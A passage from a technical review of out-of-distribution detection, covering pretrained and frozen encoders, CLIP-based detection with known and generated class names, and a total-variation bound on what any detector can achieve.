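The genomics experiment is closer to real novelty because it splits its classes by discovery date. The known classes are ten groups of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the novel test classes are 60 groups discovered after 2016. Each input is a stretch of DNA 250 letters long. Detecting novel classes matters in practice because 60% to 80% of the sequences in a real sample can come from classes that nobody has studied.

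The best earlier detector, built on a convolutional network, had an AUROC of 66%. Fort and colleagues instead used a transformer, which they pretrained to predict the 15% of letters they had hidden in unlabelled sequences. After fine-tuning on the ten known classes, its AUROC was 77%. Novel groups that were genetically more distant from their nearest known relative also tended to be easier to detect with the transformer, whereas AUROC had no relation to genetic distance with the convolutional network and the Mahalanobis distance.

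This pretraining was hardly broad, though, because the unlabelled sequences came from the task's own training and validation sets, the latter of which added groups discovered between 2011 and 2016. The experiment therefore shows the value of learning from unlabelled data close to the task. The architecture changed too, so we can't tell how much of the 11 points came from the pretraining.

### Frozen encoders and two unlike detectors

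Fort and colleagues used labels to fine-tune the network and to compute a mean for each class. In *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (May 2026), Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil tested whether newer encoders need either step. They kept every encoder frozen and gave the detectors only unlabelled known inputs. To check that the results did not depend on one scoring method, they compared two detectors that work on different principles.

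A Mahalanobis distance without classes uses a single mean and covariance for all known embeddings instead of a mean for each class.

The other, called ReSCOPED, examines the known data close to the input. It trains a small diffusion model on the known embeddings to estimate $g(z) = \nabla_z \log p(z)$, the direction and rate at which known embeddings become denser around an input's embedding $z$. It then compares the steepness of this density with its curvature:

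$$T(z) = \frac{\lVert g(z)\rVert^2}{-\operatorname{Tr}\big(\nabla_z g(z)\big)}.$$

A standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions shows what the ratio measures. Here $g(z) = -z$ and the denominator equals $d$, so $T(z) = \lVert z\rVert^2/d$. Almost all samples lie about $\sqrt{d}$ from the centre, so their $T$ is close to 1. The centre has the highest density, but its $T$ of 0 is untypical. Real embeddings do not follow such a simple distribution, so ReSCOPED records which values of $T$ are common among known inputs and treats uncommon values as signs of novelty.

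Barkley and colleagues ran 59 pairings of an encoder with a detection task, 51 on images and eight on text. The most demanding image tests used 200 ImageNet classes as the known set and SSB-hard and NINCO as the novel ones. The encoders came from DINOv3, a 2025 successor to DINO that also trains without labels. The table gives AUROC for three sizes:

| DINOv3 encoder | SSB-hard, Mahalanobis | SSB-hard, ReSCOPED | NINCO, Mahalanobis | NINCO, ReSCOPED |
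|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.714 | 0.617 | 0.700 | 0.612 |
| Base | 0.795 | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.838 |
| Large | 0.865 | 0.855 | 0.908 | 0.910 |

Averaged over the two tests, the gap between the detectors shrank from 0.093 on the small encoder, where the Mahalanobis distance was better, to 0.037 on the base encoder, where ReSCOPED was better, and to only 0.005 on the large one. Labels and fine-tuning also seem to matter less than they did in 2021. With CIFAR-100 as the known set and CIFAR-10 as the novel one, ReSCOPED on the frozen large encoder reached 94.3%, within two points of the best fine-tuned transformer.

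Barkley and colleagues conclude that detection may come to depend less on the choice of detector than on whether the representation exposes the relevant differences. Their results support this for two detectors, but others might do better. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) shows that a small change to the score can still improve detection on strong pretrained networks. The method rescales every embedding to the same length before computing the Mahalanobis distance. Across three ImageNet classifiers, its rate of wrongly accepting novel images was on average seven percentage points lower than that of the best previous method.

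The link between accuracy and detection, which training recipes had obscured, also reappears with frozen encoders. *One Dinomaly2 Detect Them All* (2025) tested a range of encoders on finding defects in manufactured objects and compared the results with their linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on frozen embeddings, so its accuracy measures how well the embeddings separate categories. Linear-probe accuracy accounted for 91% of the variation in defect detection across encoders ($R^2 = 0.91$). A scratched part is a different kind of novelty from an unseen species, and nearly all the encoders scored above 98% on defect detection, so the result is weak evidence about hard near-OOD cases. Still, it fits the idea that accuracy predicts detection best when it reflects the quality of the representation rather than the recipe for the final classifier.

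### Model size is not breadth

The three DINOv3 encoders in the table were pretrained on the same collection of about 1.7 billion images, so broader data cannot explain the rise from 0.714 to 0.865 on SSB-hard. The rise came with larger models, which presumably kept more of the distinctions in the images. The small encoder reached only 0.700 on NINCO despite the same broad pretraining, so broad data is not enough if the network is too small to represent the differences in it.

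Barkley and colleagues also compared three generations of DINO at a fixed size, which differed in both training data and training method. Average AUROC over nine tasks rose from 0.961 to 0.975 and then 0.990. Almost nine tenths of that rise comes from a single far-OOD test, with CIFAR-10 as the known set and house numbers as the novel images, where the Mahalanobis distance improved from 0.761 to 0.990. With CIFAR-100 as the novel set, the Mahalanobis distance scored 0.895, 0.952 and 0.923, so the newest generation did worse than the one before it. ReSCOPED improved with each generation on this pair, from 0.819 to 0.894 and then 0.919.

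An encoder can thus be better in general but worse at one near-OOD task under a given detector. *DINOv3* (2025) reports gains of 6 to 13 percentage points over DINOv2 in classifying sketches, artistic renderings and objects in unusual settings. These images show known classes with a changed appearance. Recognising them better should reduce one kind of needless stop, but it doesn't guarantee that the encoder separates deer from cattle.

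### Results on text

Text is another test of whether larger pretrained models make detection easier. Barkley and colleagues averaged the internal vectors for all the words in an input into one embedding, then applied the same two detectors. They compared BERT, a language model from 2018, with three sizes of Qwen3, a family released in 2025. In the model names, B stands for billion parameters.

In CLINC150, the known inputs are requests that a digital assistant can handle, sorted into 150 intents, and the novel ones are requests outside its scope. In the SST test, the known texts are sentences from film reviews, and the novel ones come from other datasets.

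| Frozen model | CLINC150, Mahalanobis | CLINC150, ReSCOPED | SST, Mahalanobis | SST, ReSCOPED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.791 | 0.815 | 0.965 | 0.802 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.856 | 0.856 | 0.939 | 0.764 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.867 | 0.861 | 0.934 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.903 | 0.900 | 0.951 | 0.949 |

The largest Qwen3 model also beat the best fine-tuned version of BERT on CLINC150, where BERT scored 0.821, but not on SST, where the Mahalanobis distance gave its best result on plain BERT and fine-tuning BERT raised AUROC to 0.981. One possible reason is that texts from different collections differ in style and subject, which even an older model represents well, while an out-of-scope request can look much like one the assistant can handle. If so, the larger models helped most on the nearer kind of novelty. But the comparison with BERT mixes many differences, including size, training text and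 training objective, and comparing the Qwen3 models with each other mainly shows the effect of size.

Older and newer language models also differ in how their embeddings are spread. *Trust The Typical* (2026) describes the embeddings of earlier models as lying in narrow cones and those of large language models as spreading out evenly in all directions. Embeddings in a narrow cone all point in nearly the same direction, so the distances between them reflect differences in content less well than they do when embeddings are evenly spread. This would explain why simple detectors catch up on newer models, but it doesn't show whether the even spread comes from model size, data or training method.

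Smaller models can also do well on these tasks. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method*, used a compact sentence encoder and learned boundaries around several clusters of known requests, partly to avoid the cost of running large language models. They report better detection than all the methods they compared it with on CLINC150 and two other datasets.

How word vectors are combined into a single embedding can also matter. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) replaced simple averaging with a learned method that uses information from individual tokens, the words or parts of words that a model processes. This cut FPR95 from 27.8% for the previous best method to 4.7% on a summarisation task, but only from 77.1% to 70.4% on English-to-French translation. Averaging can therefore hide a difference that the model represents, as it seems to have done in the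 summarisation task. The translation result suggests that a better way of combining the vectors cannot always recover such a difference.

The stopping proposal is easier to apply to text models because they already compute these embeddings while processing a prompt. Barkley and colleagues estimate that ReSCOPED adds about 5.4 milliseconds to the 4-billion-parameter model's processing time, and they propose using it to reject a request before the model writes any answer. Scores based on the first few words were unstable, so the check works best on the complete request.

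### Changing the pretraining data alone

None of these comparisons changes only the pretraining data while keeping the model fixed. Bitterwolf and colleagues came closest. They collected ImageNet classifiers of the same architecture, with and without pretraining on ImageNet-21k, and tested them on NINCO. The table gives FPR95, averaged over the novel classes, for the best of up to eleven detectors on each network.

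| Architecture | Accuracy without (%) | Accuracy with (%) | FPR95 without (%) | FPR95 with (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 81.1 | 86.0 | 57.1 | 27.5 |
| BiT | 78.0 | 82.3 | 64.1 | 40.7 |
| SwinV2-B | 84.6 | 86.3 | 60.0 | 37.4 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 84.4 | 86.3 | 58.6 | 40.5 |
| DeiT3-B | 85.1 | 86.7 | 56.9 | 47.7 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 85.1 | 85.6 | 54.4 | 45.4 |

Pretraining on the larger dataset reduced the error for all six architectures, by between 9 and 30 percentage points. Every figure looks better than it should because the best detector was chosen after seeing the results, but the pattern also holds for one fixed detector, the relative Mahalanobis distance. This detector subtracts an input's distance to the known data as a whole from its distance to the nearest class, and it improved for all six architectures, by 3 to 26 points. The plain Mahalanobis distance improved greatly for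 ViT-B but got slightly worse for EfficientNetV2-M.

Higher accuracy explains only part of the gain. Pretraining made EfficientNetV2-M half a point more accurate but lowered its FPR95 by nine points. The pretrained BiT, at 82.3% accuracy, did better at detection than every network without pretraining, including several with accuracies around 85%. With the best detector for each network, the networks without pretraining performed about equally well, whatever their accuracy. Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that pretraining helps both by raising accuracy, which improves MSP, and by producing better embeddings, which help detectors that use embeddings directly.

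*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Relative Angles* (2024) found the same general advantage for ImageNet-21k pretraining on NINCO, using another new detector. No detector was best on every network tested, and the simple energy score performed best on the pretrained Swin transformer.

More pretraining images did not always help. Bitterwolf and colleagues tested an EfficientNet-B7 that was also trained on JFT-300M, a collection of about 300 million images. Its accuracy was higher than that of the version trained on ImageNet-1K alone (86.8% versus 84.9%), but its best FPR95 was worse (55.7% versus 53.7%). Two vision transformers pretrained on CLIP's captioned images, or a similar collection, and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K had FPR95s of 49% and 54%. Adding an intermediate training stage on about 12,000 labelled ImageNet categories lowered these to 40% and 39%.

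These comparisons suggest that the number of distinctions in the pretraining task matters more than the number of images. Training on captions such as "a seal on a beach" does little to make a network separate one kind of seal from another, while training on separate labels for each kind requires it. The comparisons did not control for training method, so this is only an inference. Another possible explanation is that the labelled categories included some of the novel classes in the test.

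Comparisons between DINO-style encoders and CLIP are harder to interpret. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared encoders pretrained on ImageNet-1K with CLIP and DINOv2. Both broadly trained encoders did far better than the ImageNet encoders, and DINOv2 beat CLIP when the novel classes differed only slightly from the known ones. Learning without captions may explain DINOv2's advantage on fine distinctions, but the two encoders were also trained on different images.

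*Data or Language Supervision* (2025) removed that difference by training both methods from scratch on the same 10 million images, with the same architecture and number of passes. The two encoders were about equally good at classifying ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and the CLIP version was clearly better at telling car models apart. This test measured classification, not detection, so it doesn't directly contradict the other result, but it weakens the case that DINOv2's advantage comes from training without captions. The choice or quantity of its images is at least as plausible a cause.

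The benefit may also be smaller when the task is far from ordinary photographs. *Evaluating Self-Supervised Learning in Medical Imaging* (2024) found that the effect of an encoder's starting weights on detection varied with the architecture, the training method and the known dataset. An encoder that separates seals from sea lions may therefore not separate a rare disease from a common one.

The matched ImageNet networks nevertheless give good evidence that broader pretraining can improve near-OOD detection beyond its effect on accuracy. However, Li and colleagues compared 54 models covering nine architectures and six kinds of pretraining, and found that larger models and datasets add useful distinctions for near-OOD tasks extremely slowly. In the NINCO comparison, the best combination of network and detector still had an FPR95 of 27.5%, so a system that relied on it to stop would fail to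 stop for more than a quarter of those unfamiliar objects.

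## Can a model detect novelty from class names alone?

Most of the detectors discussed so far needed images of the known classes, either to train a classifier or to measure what typical embeddings look like, but CLIP needs only the class names. A user can type "sparrow, gull, heron" to get a classifier for those birds, and several methods add a detection score to it. Researchers can also change the names while keeping the encoder fixed, which helps separate the encoder's contribution to detection from that of the names.

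### How CLIP matches images to names

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which OpenAI trained together on its 400 million captioned images. Both produce vectors of the same length, so an image can be compared directly with a piece of text. The measure is cosine similarity, which depends only on the angle between the two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

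Each training step takes a batch of $N$ images, with embeddings $u_i$, and their captions, with embeddings $v_i$. The loss for the images is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{\cos(u_i, v_i)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{\cos(u_i, v_j)/\tau}},$$

and a second term does the same for the captions. The loss is low when every image lies closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much small differences in similarity matter, with lower values making them matter more.

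To build a classifier, the user puts each class name into a phrase such as "this is a photo of a heron". CLIP then labels an image with the name whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's. It always picks one of the names, even if none fits, so it will mislabel a heron if "heron" is not on the list. Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) therefore argue in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that such models still make a closed-set assumption, through the list of names rather than the training data.

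### Scoring against the known names

The simplest detector uses nothing but the known names. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, call theirs maximum concept matching (MCM). It is MSP with cosine similarities in place of logits. If $s_i(x)$ is the similarity between image $x$ and the $i$-th of $K$ known names, the score is

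$$s_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_i \frac{e^{s_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}.$$

Suppose an image has similarities of 0.26, 0.21 and 0.19 to three known names. At a temperature of 0.01, the top probability is

$$\frac{e^{26}}{e^{26} + e^{21} + e^{19}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-5} + e^{-7}} \approx 0.99,$$

so the detector accepts the image. But the 0.99 means only that the first name fits much better than the other two. A name that isn't on the list might fit better still.

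(Ming and colleagues use a temperature of 1, at which the same image scores about 0.35. The lower figure is not a problem in itself, because the threshold moves with it.)

With ordinary classifiers, the maximum logit often detects novelty better than MSP, but Ming and colleagues found that MSP does better for CLIP on large tasks. A novel image can match its closest class name about as well as a known image does, but a known image's best match stands out more from its other matches. With ImageNet-1K as the known set and four mostly far novel sets, applying the softmax lowered average FPR95 from 69% to 43%. Ming and colleagues also proved that, at a high enough temperature, using the softmax lets through no more novel images than using raw similarity. The proof assumes that, apart from its best match, a novel image fits all the known names about equally well.

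That assumption is doubtful when the known classes are a hundred bird species, because a novel warbler should fit the known warblers much better than the known gulls. *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Cao, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports such a test, on a dataset of bird species split into known and novel halves. MCM had an AUROC of 67.5%, compared with 73.0% for raw similarity. Similar known names also split the probability between them, as in the husky example.

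MCM did much better on an easier near-OOD test. Ming and colleagues chose ten ImageNet classes as known and twenty similar ones as novel, with pairs such as dog and wolf. MCM had an AUROC of 98.7% and an FPR95 of 5%. The Mahalanobis distance, computed on embeddings from the same image encoder, had an AUROC of 85.6% and an FPR95 of 78%, although it used images of the known classes and MCM did not. In this test, the class names were better reference points than the averages of real images.

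Extra training on known images did not help detection either. Ming and colleagues trained a linear classifier on ImageNet using a larger CLIP encoder, and the training raised accuracy from 73.3% to 84.1%. The more accurate classifier was again the worse detector, as its MSP had an average FPR95 of 53.7% on the four mostly far sets, compared with 38.2% for MCM without any extra training.

But detection is fairly easy with ten well-separated known classes. When *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used a hundred ImageNet classes as known and those ten as novel, MCM's AUROC fell to 87.2% and it wrongly accepted 60% of novel images.

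### Supplying the names of the novel classes

Fort and colleagues added the names of the novel classes to the list and applied the softmax across all the names. They used the total probability of the known classes as the score, as in their experiment with labelled novel images.

Suppose that the image in the example belongs to a novel class and has a similarity of 0.29 to that class's name. The known names' share becomes

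$$\frac{e^{26} + e^{21} + e^{19}}{e^{26} + e^{21} + e^{19} + e^{29}} \approx 0.05,$$

and the detector now rejects the image. Its embedding and its similarities to the three known names are the same as before.

The effect on real images was also large. With CIFAR-100 as the known set and CIFAR-10 as the novel one, AUROC rose from 69.5% with only the hundred known class names to 94.7% when Fort and colleagues added the ten novel names (their introduction gives 94.8%). With the sets swapped, it rose from 89.2% to 94.7%. The final figures match because, when both sets of names are used, swapping the sets only reverses the score. The author who took this test by hand also used only the CIFAR-10 names, and scored 95.9%.

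Adding the single word "number" to the CIFAR-100 names raised AUROC on house numbers, an easy case, from 93.1% to 99.7%. But extra text doesn't always help. When Fort and colleagues added "the opposite of" followed by each CIFAR-100 name, AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 61.4%, lower than with the known names alone.

Since only the list changed, the information that separated most of the novel images from the known ones must already have been in CLIP. The image encoder placed deer closer to "deer" than to the names of the known animals, but a detector with only the known names could not use that. The added names came from people who knew which classes the test contained. Detection therefore relied on both the encoder's distinctions and a list of the alternatives worth considering. With both, the task is ordinary classification into 110 classes. The stopping proposal was attractive because it seemed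 to require less.

Even a user who knows the name of every novel class that might appear may still have a poor detector. Cao and colleagues also tested CLIP with the true names of the novel classes. Average FPR95 fell to 0.2% on the two ImageNet sets that include dogs and wolves, but it was still 61% on birds. Perhaps the image embeddings do not separate the bird species, or perhaps the text encoder does not connect their names with the right visual features; the experiment does not show which.

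### Generating candidate names

Designers can rarely list the novel classes in advance, so later methods try to produce useful names automatically. *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* (Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces ZOC, which generates a separate list of names for each test image. ZOC adds a caption generator to CLIP's image encoder and trains the generator on a standard captioning dataset. The 35 most probable words at each position in the caption become the candidate names. CLIP then compares the image with the known and candidate names, and the candidates' total probability measures novelty.

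The candidates don't have to include the right name. In one example, the known classes were six kinds of vehicle and animal, and the test image showed a boat. "Boat" was not among the generated words, but other words fitted the image better than the known names. The method fails when a candidate describes a known class. For some photographs of espresso, a known class, the caption writer produced "coffee", which took probability away from "espresso" and made the image look novel.

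In tests with 20 known classes and 80 novel ones from CIFAR-100, ZOC had an AUROC of 82.1%, compared with 78.1% for CLIP given only the known names. CLIP fine-tuned on images of the known classes did slightly better than ZOC, at 83.5%. On TinyImageNet, ZOC reached 84.6%, not far above the 83.0% that Vaze and colleagues got from a small, well-trained network, though the two studies may have divided the classes differently. ZOC also scaled badly. With all thousand ImageNet classes known, Jiang and colleagues list an average AUROC of 81.8% for ZOC and 90.8% for MCM, so the generated names made detection worse.

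Jiang and colleagues' own method, NegLabel, uses one fixed list of words for all images. It starts with tens of thousands of nouns and adjectives from WordNet, a large database of English words. For each word, it measures the distance to every known name in CLIP's text embedding and takes the 5th percentile of those distances. This is close to the distance to the nearest known name but less sensitive to a single odd one. The 10,000 most distant words become "negative labels". NegLabel then computes the same score as Fort and colleagues, but uses these words in place of the true novel names and sets the temperature to 0.01. To reduce the effect of accidental matches, it divides the words into 100 groups, computes a score for each group and averages the results.

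To explain why irrelevant words can help, Jiang and colleagues treat each one as a weak yes-or-no test. Suppose that an image of a known class has a 1% chance of matching any given negative word, and an image of a novel class has a 2% chance. With 1,000 words, the expected numbers of matches are 10 and 20, with standard deviations of about 3 and 4. With 10,000 words, they are 100 and 200, with standard deviations of about 10 and 14, so the two groups overlap far less. The gap between the expected numbers grows in proportion to the number of words $M$, but the spread only in proportion to $\sqrt{M}$.

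The argument holds only if the words are independent and novel images match them more often than known images do. Both become less true as the list grows, because the added words overlap in meaning and are closer to the known names. On ImageNet-1K, average AUROC rose from 91.6% with 1,000 words to 94.2% with 10,000, then fell to 92.7% with 50,000.

NegLabel's way of choosing words suits far novelty better than near novelty. The name of a near-OOD class tends to be close to a known name, so NegLabel is likely to discard the word that would fit best. NegLabel still helped in the test with a hundred known ImageNet classes, where AUROC rose from 87.2% to 90.2% and FPR95 fell from 60% to 40%.

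Cao and colleagues instead ask a language model for names that are likely to be confused with the known ones. Their method is called EOE. For near-OOD detection, it requests three visually similar categories for each known class, taken from different groups of things. For a set of bird species, it requests 500 other species of bird. If $p_i(x)$ is the softmax probability of the $i$-th name, the score subtracts part of the best generated name's probability from that of the best known name:

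$$s_{\text{EOE}}(x) = \max_{i \,\in\, \text{known}} p_i(x) - 0.25 \max_{k \,\in\, \text{generated}} p_k(x).$$

Cao and colleagues ran it on the same CLIP model as the alternatives. The table gives AUROC in percent. In the last four rows, half of one dataset's classes are known and the rest are novel.

| Known and novel classes | MCM | Raw similarity | EOE | True novel names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
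| ImageNet-10 against ImageNet-20 | 98.7 | 98.1 | 99.1 | 99.8 |
| ImageNet-20 against ImageNet-10 | 97.9 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 99.9 |
| Dishes | 91.8 | 90.8 | 92.0 | 97.8 |
| Pet breeds | 84.9 | 88.5 | 90.3 | 95.6 |
| Bird species | 67.5 | 73.0 | 73.4 | 81.4 |
| Car models | 68.7 | 74.8 | 71.6 | 83.7 |

As with ZOC, a generated name can help detect a novel class even when the name is wrong. Images of a steam locomotive matched the generated name "submarine", and antelopes matched "giraffe". But over the last four rows, EOE and raw similarity had the same average AUROC, 81.8%, so the language model's suggestions didn't improve it, although they lowered FPR95 from 64% to 61%. The true names raised average AUROC to 89.6%. CLIPN, which uses a large additional dataset to train a second text encoder on prompts containing "no", averaged 83.2%.

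EOE also requires its user to anticipate whether the novelty will be far, near or fine-grained and choose a prompt to match. Cao and colleagues point out that it depends on the language model's knowledge of the known classes, which may be inadequate if they are very specialised or new. *NegAS* (2026) applies generated names to object detection and, like NegLabel, keeps those least similar to the known names.

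### Does a longer list solve the problem?

If the right name helps so much, giving CLIP every noun in the dictionary might help too. Miller and colleagues tested this in a broader study of vision-language models. They ran each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images twice, first with all thousand class names, to identify the images that the model labelled correctly, and then without the image's own name, so that any answer was an error. A good detector should score the correct answers from the first run higher than the errors from the second.

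The test is hard because the remaining 999 names often include classes similar to the missing one. At a threshold that kept 95% of CLIP's correct answers, only 46% of the accepted answers were correct, which gives an FPR95 of about 69%. Even this result overstates the model's performance, because images it mislabelled in the first run don't count as known.

Miller and colleagues tested six models. They measured detection mainly by AuPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, which, like AUROC, covers all thresholds.

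| Model | Accuracy (%) | AuPR (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 62.1 | 71.5 | 79.7 |
| CoCa | 63.4 | 71.7 | 79.0 |
| ALIGN | 65.2 | 74.7 | 81.0 |
| SigLIP | 75.7 | 76.2 | 81.0 |
| ImageBind | 76.8 | 79.1 | 82.8 |
| LanguageBind | 78.5 | 80.7 | 83.9 |

AuPR always rises with accuracy, as Vaze and colleagues' correlation would predict. Part of the rise is automatic, because a random detector's AuPR equals the share of correct answers in the pool, which is 38% for CLIP and 44% for LanguageBind. AUROC does not depend on that share, and it is still about four points higher for the most accurate model than for the least accurate. The correlation therefore seems real but modest, and the evidence comes from only six models.

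Higher accuracy did not clearly go with higher AuPR among seven object detectors, which must find and label several objects in each picture. ViLD had the highest mean average precision when all the names were available, 46.4%, but the lowest AuPR, 60.1%. VLDet had the highest AuPR, 79.8%, with a mean average precision of 40.6%. ViLD made about 1.5 million false detections when the right names were missing, thirteen times as many as VLDet, which would lower its AuPR. But OV-DETR made just as many and still reached 75.8%, so the number of false detections cannot fully explain ViLD's low AuPR.

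The classifiers' accuracy and open-set performance both declined as the list of names grew. Miller and colleagues took the extra names from WordNet and chose ones related to the ImageNet classes, but not too closely, meaning that they shared a grandparent in WordNet's hierarchy but not a parent. They conclude that using an entire vocabulary of nouns may not be feasible.

NegLabel succeeded with 10,000 extra words, but it selects words far from the known names, and its performance also declines once the list extends to closer ones. Together, the two results suggest that the names most likely to match a near-OOD image, those close to the known names, are also the most likely to match images of known classes.

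Adding names may also help for reasons unrelated to their meaning. Miller and colleagues added random strings such as "braxl" and treated an image as unknown if its best match was one of them. With 2,500 strings, ImageBind's errors on images whose class name was missing fell from 50,000 to about 22,900, while its accuracy fell from 76.8% to 68.4%. One string, "awy", was especially good at catching errors. CLIP gained much less, with its AuPR rising from 71.5% to 72.8%. For some models, the strings mainly caught low-confidence errors that a threshold would have rejected anyway. An improvement from extra names is therefore not in itself evidence that the model has recognised what the novel image shows.

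A detector built from text also depends on how its user phrases that text. *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection* (Lee, Cao and colleagues, 2025) found that detectors using both known and novel prompts tolerated common image noise well but were highly sensitive to wording. Ming and colleagues lowered MCM's average FPR95 from 38.2% to 35.2% by averaging over five phrasings of each class name, such as "a blurry photo of a heron". High scores on the older tests may also not carry over to harder ones. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Noda, Miyai and colleagues, 2025) reports that CLIP-based detectors struggle on these harder tests.

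### Multimodal language models

*Vision Also You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces MM-OOD, which uses a multimodal language model to suggest names based on what the known classes look like, since such models accept images as well as text. For each known class, MM-OOD selects the image whose CLIP embedding is closest to the class average. It then prompts LLaVA-1.5, a multimodal model with 7 billion parameters, with this image and the class name to list similar-looking categories. The prompt includes sample answers, such as "gray wolf", "black stone" and "red panda" for a husky. CLIP then scores each test image with EOE's formula. The method needs images of the known classes, so it no longer works from names alone.

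Its near-OOD results, averaged over ImageNet-10 against ImageNet-20 and the reverse, were better than those of the plain scores:

| Method | AUROC (%) | FPR95 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw similarity | 97.98 | 9.76 |
| MCM | 98.50 | 7.39 |
| EOE | 98.65 | 6.69 |
| MM-OOD | 98.97 | 4.51 |
| True novel names | 99.87 | 0.20 |

On the easy near-OOD test, MM-OOD accepted fewer than half as many novel images as raw similarity did, but every method already scores close to the maximum on this test.

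MM-OOD gained almost nothing on far-OOD tests. Showing LLaVA the known images kept its suggestions too close to the known classes, so for these tests Xu and colleagues instead showed it images of imagined novel classes, made with an image generator. AUROC averaged 99.56% over birds, cars, dishes and pets. Raw similarity averaged 99.54% and was slightly better on birds and pets. On ImageNet-1K, MM-OOD's best average was 83.8%. Ming and colleagues had reported 90.8% for MCM on the same novel sets with the same size of encoder, though figures for a given method vary somewhat between papers.

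A language model's general ability doesn't seem to determine how well it works for this task either. Xu and colleagues got worse results on dishes when they replaced LLaVA with Qwen2-VL, and Cao and colleagues found that EOE had a lower FPR95 on ImageNet-10 with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2 than with GPT-3.5.

In MM-OOD, the multimodal model never receives the test images. It only suggests names, and CLIP's embeddings determine whether an image is novel. The results therefore do not show how well such a model would detect novelty if a user gave it each image with the list of known classes and asked whether any class fit the image.

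## Why does the representation limit every detector?

Almost every detector described so far computes its score from an embedding, including those that use logits or class names. If a known image and a novel image have the same embedding, they get the same score, and no threshold can separate them.

Near novelty can come down to a very small detail. The monarch butterfly is one of the thousand ImageNet classes, and the viceroy, a different species, is not. They look almost identical, but Galil and colleagues point out that a viceroy has a black line across its hindwing that a monarch lacks. All 525 of their classifiers labelled more than half of the viceroys as monarchs. (This does not prove that detection failed. The classifiers had to choose one of the thousand labels, and a viceroy labelled "monarch" could still have received a low score.)

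To reject a viceroy, a detector needs an embedding that changes when the line is present and a score that gives weight to this change, even though lighting, background and wing angle also change the embedding. An embedding can therefore contain the information that separates two species without the detector using it.

### A bound that holds for any score

Let $P$ be the distribution of embeddings for known inputs and $Q$ the distribution for novel ones. With its threshold fixed, a detector accepts some set $A$ of embeddings. It therefore accepts a share $P(A)$ of the known inputs and $Q(A)$ of the novel ones. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) defines the total variation distance between two distributions as the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any one set:

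$$\delta(P, Q) = \sup_{B} \, |P(B) - Q(B)|.$$

The detector's accepted set is one of the sets $B$ in this definition, so

$$P(A) - Q(A) \le \delta(P, Q).$$

This proof does not depend on how the detector computes its score, so it also applies to future methods.

The distance is easy to calculate if embeddings fall into a few bins, with probabilities $p_i$ for known inputs and $q_i$ for novel ones. The gap $P(A) - Q(A)$ is the sum of $p_i - q_i$ over the accepted bins, and it is largest when the detector accepts exactly the bins where $p_i$ exceeds $q_i$. Because both sets of probabilities add up to 1, the positive differences add up to the same amount as the negative ones. Each therefore makes up half of the total:

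$$\delta(P, Q) = \frac{1}{2} \sum_i |p_i - q_i|.$$

Here is an example with three bins:

| | Bin 1 | Bin 2 | Bin 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known inputs | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Novel inputs | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Difference | +0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The distance $\delta$ is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.2, so a detector that accepts 95% of known inputs must accept at least 75% of novel ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Overlap Index* (2024) calls $1 - \delta$, here 0.8, the overlap between the distributions.

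The best possible detector does worse than 75% at this threshold. It accepts bins 1 and 2 completely and half of bin 3 at random, which lets in 95% of known inputs and 90% of novel ones. The gap between these shares reaches 0.2 only if the detector accepts bin 1 alone, and then it rejects 30% of known inputs. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022), which applies the same inequality to privacy attacks, notes that the bound is tight only where the ROC curve (the share of known inputs accepted, plotted against the share of novel ones) has a slope of 1. Stopping systems usually need to accept nearly all known inputs, and the curve tends to be flatter in that range.

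The bound also limits AUROC to $1 - (1-\delta)^2/2$, which is 0.68 in this example. The best detector for these three bins has an AUROC of 0.605.

Further calculation on the embeddings cannot increase the distance, because any set of logits or scores corresponds to some set of embeddings. Fine-tuning changes the embeddings, so it can increase the distance. A detector such as GRAM, which also uses activations from earlier in the network, has a different bound, given by the distance between the distributions of all the values it uses.

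The bound is hard to apply directly to real networks. A network rarely gives two different photographs exactly the same embedding, so in principle the distance could be close to 1 even for viceroys and monarchs. But the difference might survive only as tiny variations in hundreds of coordinates, which no practical detector could learn to use. Detection in practice therefore depends on how much of the difference a detector can recover.

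### How training removes a distinction

Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, describe conditions under which the distance must be exactly zero. Suppose that an image consists of two statistically independent parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The network trains on a task that depends only on $x_1$, while the classes that matter to the user depend only on $x_2$. Suppose also that training produces the most compressed embedding $z$ that still solves the task. Any information about $x_2$ would make the embedding less compressed without helping with the task, so

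$$I(x_2; z) = 0,$$

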